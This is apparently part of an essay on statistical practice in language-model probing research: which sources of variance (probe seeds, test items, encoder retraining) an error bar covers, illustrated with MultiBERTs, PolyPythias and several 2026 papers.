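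Zhu and colleagues try to calculate in advance how much training data is needed. They use a generalization bound, which is a guarantee on how far a fitted probe's accuracy can be from the best possible, and choose enough examples to bring the bound down to half the gap seen in a pilot. For a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers, they calculate a bound of 0.039 with 65,536 examples. However, they count 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, when 4,097 weights that can each take 2³² values have (2³²)^4,097 possible settings. With that count, the bound is above 1 (own calculation), and since two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, it guarantees nothing. The dataset sizes they recommend gave a power above 0.8 in their own experiments, so the method may still work as a rough guide, even though the guarantee doesn't support it.

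### Estimating each part separately

The methods so far give one interval that combines several sources of variation. A variance component analysis estimates how much each source contributes, and a researcher can use these estimates to decide whether to add more seeds, test items or encoders.

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, did this for language models that answer questions in several languages. They sampled five answers per question from each model. The standard deviation across the five sets of answers to the original questions gives the part due to random sampling. To get the part due to the test set, they bootstrapped the questions separately for each set of answers and averaged the resulting variation. The table gives standard deviations in F1 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns are averages over languages.

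| Model | Between languages | Test questions | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarus-7B | 8.92 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 11.03 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| aya-expanse-8B | 12.01 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| gemma2-9B | 5.05 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The randomness here comes from the choice of words in an answer rather than from training a probe, so the pattern is instructive but the numbers don't carry over. For every model, an interval based only on repeated answers would miss more than half of the variance within a language. It would also miss nearly all the variance that matters for a claim about languages in general. Probing studies that generalise from ten tasks to "linguistic information" have a similar problem, with tasks in place of languages.

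Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use linear mixed-effects models, which estimate all the parts in one fit. Applied to probes, such a model would describe each run's score on each sentence as

overall mean + effect of the sentence + effect of the encoder + effect of the probe seed + remainder

The model treats every effect except the overall mean as a random draw and estimates the variance of each. To compare two probes, the researcher fits the model once with a single mean for both and once with a separate mean for each, then tests whether the second version fits significantly better. Because both probes' scores on a sentence share that sentence's effect, the comparison is automatically paired. The researcher can also add sentence properties, such as length or rare words, to the model and test whether the gap between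 the probes depends on them.

AUC doesn't fit this scheme directly because it measures performance on a whole test set rather than on a single sentence. The researcher would have to use a per-sentence score, such as whether the probe's prediction was right or how much probability it gave the correct label.

Hagmann and colleagues also calculate a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sentences. They cite a convention under which values below 50 percent are poor and values above 90 percent are excellent. A high value means that retraining rarely changes which sentences a model handles well. A small difference between two models can still be unreliable, because a test set with very easy and very hard sentences raises the coefficient without making the estimated difference more precise.

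A statistically significant difference in these tests can also be small. Hagmann and colleagues reran a published comparison of two text summarisation methods and compared the best run of each. The new method scored 44.41 on a standard measure of word overlap, and the old one scored 44.09. With thousands of test articles, the p-value was below 0.0001, but the gap was only a tenth of the standard deviation between articles.

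### Training the encoder again

In most probing studies, the largest source of variation left out is retraining the encoder. Klubička and Kelleher call their subject BERT, but they probe only one set of weights. Training BERT again would give different weights, and the norms of the resulting vectors might carry slightly different information.

Encoders trained with the same recipe can differ greatly on some measures and very little on others. Across the 25 unmodified BERT models of Sellam and colleagues, the pronoun classifiers had an accuracy of 62.6 ±1.2 percent, but their bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this range comes from training the classifiers, but Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part to the encoders. A researcher with only one of these models could have trained 50 classifiers on it and found a narrow interval around a low or high bias correlation, depending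 on the model.

The released version of BERT that most researchers use isn't always typical either. After fine-tuning, it scores within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks, but it beats all of them at recognising duplicate questions and does worse than all of them at finding answers in a text. Small differences in the training setup may partly explain this.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied the same issue in models that generate text. They trained Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They then trained linear probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. The probe scores were similar across seeds throughout training, and scores rose in the same phases for every seed.

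This is reassuring for claims about large effects, such as whether a model of this kind represents parts of speech at all, but it is weaker evidence about small ones. For example, Van der Wal and colleagues report that probe scores over training have a correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. They pool all the tasks and training stages, so the correlation mainly reflects that some tasks are easier than others and that all models improve during training. A consistent difference of 0.002 between two encoders would barely affect it.

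Models with similar average scores can also behave differently. On multiple-choice tests, the models' accuracies were close, but their agreement with the seed 0 model of the same size ended at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two of the 50 runs went wrong, both at 410 million parameters, with sudden jumps in training loss and a drop in accuracy. Two failures in the ten runs at that size give a 95 percent interval of 3 to 56 percent for the true failure rate (own calculation). Someone who studies only one encoder can't tell whether it came from a typical run or a failed one.

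With m encoders and k probe runs on each, the last two parts of the variance become

V(encoder run)/m + V(seed)/mk

A fixed number of probe runs is therefore best spread over as many encoders as possible. Suppose the standard deviation between encoders is 0.005 (an invented figure) and the seed standard deviation is 0.0021, as for BERT's tense scores. Fifty runs on one encoder give a standard error of 0.0050 from these two sources, while two runs on each of 25 encoders reduce it to 0.0010 (own calculations).

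Training each of the 25 BERT models took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, but the finished models are public, so a probing study can run sentences through them without training an encoder. Klubička and Kelleher's question about the norm would suit a paired design. A researcher would compute original and damaged vectors from each of the 25 models, train two probes per condition for each model, and subtract one condition's average score from the other's within each model. A one-sample t-test on the 25 differences would show whether destroying the norm lowers the score for BERT models in general on this test set, and the Multi-Bootstrap would add the uncertainty from the test sentences. This takes 50 probe runs per condition, the same number as in the original study.

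### Error bars in three papers from 2026

Recent papers handle these sources very differently. Wang and Lu's *Inference Dynamics* (2026) includes both seeds and test items. They study image classifiers that keep relying on a visual cue after its removal, and propose a correction inside the network. To compare this correction with other methods, they resample their three training seeds and then the test images, using the same draws for both methods in each comparison. Two observations from the same image are not independent, so Wang and Lu resample them together.

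These intervals could still be too narrow for two reasons. With three seeds, a bootstrap understates the seed part of the standard error by about 18 percent. Wang and Lu also describe the second step as resampling images within the selected seed. If each of the three drawn seeds gets its own draw of images, the bootstrap averages the image noise over three separate draws, even though all three networks are tested on the same images and share that noise. The image part of the standard error would then be too small by a factor of up to √3 (own calculation). Drawing the images once for all seeds, as in the Multi-Bootstrap, avoids this.

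Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, report variation between training seeds separately from their confidence intervals. They fine-tuned five language models on worked mathematics problems and tested them on a different kind. Training problems with the same solution method as the test problems helped more than training problems on the same topic, by 8.2 to 16.2 percentage points depending on the model. To compute 95 percent intervals, they averaged each test problem's results over three training seeds and then resampled only the problems. They state that the intervals apply to these trained models and leave out variation between seeds.

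Readers can't combine the two into one interval without more information, but they hardly need to here, because the difference favours the same method in all 15 combinations of model and seed. It does so again in a second experiment with new topics and methods. This second result is evidence about new training problems, which neither an interval over test problems nor a comparison of seeds can provide.

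In their study of probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues put different kinds of error bar in the same chart. The bars for probes cover only the choice of the best of 100 seeds. For the language models that they use as classifiers, they run one evaluation with no randomness in the answers, so there are no seeds to vary. Those bars show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. For each group of prompts, they calculate the variance as

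error rate × (1 − error rate)/number of prompts

and add up the groups according to their weight in the overall error.

Each choice is reasonable, and Kramár and colleagues explain in an appendix what each error bar measures. They leave variation from the test prompts out of the probes' bars because, they argue, the choice of seed adds more variance than the prompts do with test sets of this size. But some of the test groups are small. Their selected probe raises false alarms on ten of 812 very long harmless prompts (1.23 percent). A 95 percent interval for the rate on new prompts of this kind runs from about 0.6 to 2.3 percent (own calculation), and the probe's error bar includes none of that uncertainty.

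The error bar for the combined system, in which a probe handles most prompts and passes about 8 percent to a language model, is harder to interpret. It combines the error bars of the probe and the language model in proportion, so it includes test-set uncertainty for the 8 percent of prompts that the language model handles but not for the 92 percent that the probe handles.

Reporting rules allow all these practices. Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should label their error bars and explain how they calculated them and what they assumed, but the bars don't have to cover any particular source of variation. A paper that claims one architecture is better than another can satisfy the checklist with an interval over probe seeds on a single encoder, as long as the label is accurate.

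### Choosing an interval for a claim

Which parts of the variance an interval needs depends on what the claim generalises to:

| Claim | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| On this test set, probes on the original vectors score higher on average than probes on the damaged ones | Probe seeds |
| This finished probe will miss fewer than 5 percent of attacks | Test items |
| With this encoder and training set, the difference will also appear on new sentences | Probe seeds and test items |
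| This encoder's norm carries information about tense | Probe seeds, test items and training examples |
| Encoders with this architecture and training recipe store such information in the norm | All of the above and encoder training runs |
| Language models in general do so | All of the above, and also architectures, tasks and languages |

Klubička and Kelleher's intervals match the first row, but their conclusions about what BERT's norm encodes belong in the fourth or fifth. This mismatch is probably harmless for their larger effects. For example, destroying the dimension values lowers BERT's tense score from 0.91 to 0.50, and no plausible choice of test sentences would reverse that. The mismatch could, however, change the conclusion about the gap of 0.0017.

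Even a very large effect can depend on the encoder's training run, and adding test items doesn't reduce that dependence. In the taxonomic GloVe vectors, the norm alone gives an AUC of 0.66. The standard error from the test pairs is only about 0.003, even allowing for each pair appearing in both orders (own calculation), so the result is secure for these vectors. Testing whether the norm would carry as much information after another training run requires several sets of vectors, each from a different run.

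A seed interval is enough when the claim is about one encoder and one dataset. It is all a researcher needs to judge whether rerunning a published experiment would reverse its ranking, to choose how many runs to average, or to check whether a change to the training program made a probe less stable.

An interval over probe seeds is also enough when the test set contains every item of interest. If a probe predicts the grammatical gender of nouns and the test set holds all the nouns the researcher cares about, there are no other nouns to generalise to. The interval is enough for random predictions too, because their true AUC is 0.5 on any test set and the only uncertainty about their mean comes from the random draws.

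In all other cases, authors should state what a seed interval leaves out. For BERT's tense score, the full label would be "0.9135 ±0.0008, 99 percent interval for the mean over 50 probe seeds, with encoder, training data and test data fixed". Authors can also release each run's output for each test item. For 50 runs and 10,000 sentences, that is half a million numbers per condition, which fit in a small file. Any reader could then run the paired analysis that the published table doesn't allow.
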